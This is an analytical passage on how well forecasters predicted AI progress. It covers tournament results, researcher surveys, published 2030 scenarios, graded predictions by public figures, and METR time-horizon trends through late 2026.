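The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

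| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about energy technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The participants also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. A planner who responded to the AI results by making every technology forecast more optimistic would have made the energy forecasts worse.

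Over all 38 questions, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it outperformed extending the trend. That favours the trend framing, though most of the questions were not about AI and many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so a good record of forecasting AI test scores is little reason to trust someone's predicted date for AGI.

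In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

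### What AI researchers expected

In surveys, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences estimate when machines will be able to outperform people at every task. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reports.

The same researchers gave a much later date for the full automation of labour, but that date moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people checked, notes that changing a question's framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts compared answers to the same question, so the 13-year shift between surveys is more meaningful than either date by itself.

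Sarma and colleagues add that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted to earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between methods as a stronger signal. But forecasters read the same news and often one another's estimates, so their methods are not fully independent. The review also finds that too few AGI forecasts have come due to judge how well calibrated the forecasters are.

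In a newer survey, from December 2024, Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The experts on the LEAP panel came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median chance as 60 per cent by 2040, though the question also counted AI that substantially helped to solve a problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

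### Scenarios that events have overtaken

A scenario stops being useful once events have ruled it out, even though scenario writers don't claim to predict the future. The table compares some of the published scenarios for 2030 with AI's abilities in late 2026.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (Britain, 2023) | The best systems have only just moved beyond advanced generative AI | Out of date |
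| Progress stalls (OECD) | Roughly the AI of 2025 | Out of date |
| Progress slows (OECD) | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Already reached in software, at even odds of success |
| Progress continues (OECD) | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Could arrive early in software |
| Slow Burn and Open Frontier (Britain, 2026) | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Still possible |
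| Take-Off (Britain, 2026) | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Still possible |

The British Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 set of AI scenarios only 14 months after publishing it. It did so partly because AI had changed from chatbots that respond to questions into agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. That change alone goes well beyond the scenario AI Disappoints, which described incremental tools and investors losing interest.

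The OECD's scenario in which progress stalls became untenable almost as quickly. The OECD stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, when the best time horizons at 50 per cent success were a few hours. By autumn 2026 they were about a working week. Two more doublings would bring them to a working month by the end of 2027, even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. At 80 per cent success, the horizon was about three hours in May 2026 and would reach a month in 2029 at the same pace. Progress in software could therefore slow to its earlier rate and still reach the OECD's third scenario ahead of time, though other professional work may take longer.

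The newer British scenarios have lasted better partly because even Slow Burn has progress continuing until 2028, so nothing that happened in 2026 could rule it out.

Sitra's broad megatrends have hardly dated over the past decade. Its 2020 review described technology becoming embedded in everything, and its 2023 review described growing competition for digital power. Both descriptions were right, but they would have been just as right if AI had improved at a tenth of the speed. A Finnish official who relied on them could therefore still have been surprised by every result in Todd's table.

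### Predicted breaks that did not arrive

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1980 they were nowhere near that.

More recent predictions have also failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had graded five prominent forecasts and counted four as misses:

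- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on AI writing 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The exception was the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five forecasts are far too few for a success rate, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Still, the list gives some reason to doubt Todd's verdict that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Many other warnings are too vague to grade. For example, *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection, includes Anthony Aguirre's statement that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. That statement has no clear date on which it would become false.

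*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is unusually easy to check because its take-off scenario contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with the predicted 85. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

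The team graded its own work but published the individual results. Its scenario of a sudden take-off was too fast by a quarter to a third, while the forecasts of most experts and superforecasters were too slow, often by years. The take-off itself is not due until 2027, which the team says was its most likely year, with median dates somewhat later.

### Which error did forecasters make?

Most of the recent misses are of the first kind. In April 2026, when the LEAP panel was asked to forecast the 80 per cent time horizon for the end of the year, the figure stood at 1.5 hours. It would reach 3.4 hours by then if it doubled every seven months, or 5.8 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, which was METR's newer estimate. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours, in line with the slower rate. In May, before the survey had closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR had published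 the faster estimate in January, so the panel's miss was not due to an unforeseeable break in the trend.

For later years, the experts expected slower progress than either trend implied. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but the old seven-month pace would reach it in September 2027. Some may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on chips or spending, though a slowdown would also be a departure from the trend.

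The FrontierMath results are less clear, because whether forecasters missed a continuing trend or an acceleration depends on the starting point. A suitable way to extrapolate a test score is to extend the trend in the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Epoch AI's figures start at 2 per cent and end 2025 at 40.7 per cent, so the odds rose about 34-fold. Nine more months at that pace would give a score of about 90 per cent, close to the actual 94 per cent. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24 per cent in December 2024. If the trend starts there, the same method gives only 55 per cent, and the actual score looks like an acceleration.

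For the open mathematical problems, by contrast, forecasters had no earlier series to extend. AI had solved none of comparable fame, then solved many within months. Steady growth in ability could have caused this, but to predict it, a forecaster would have needed to know how much more ability the problems required than the best models had, and hardly anyone did. For a university planning its mathematics department, this was as surprising as a sudden jump in ability would have been.

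People who expected a take-off may also have missed a break. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

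The estimate is uncertain, however. If AI accounts for the same share throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, its contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the lower figure would be much less surprising. All the evidence also concerns one company. Lifland and colleagues still found it strong enough to forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Anyone can check that forecast in about a year.
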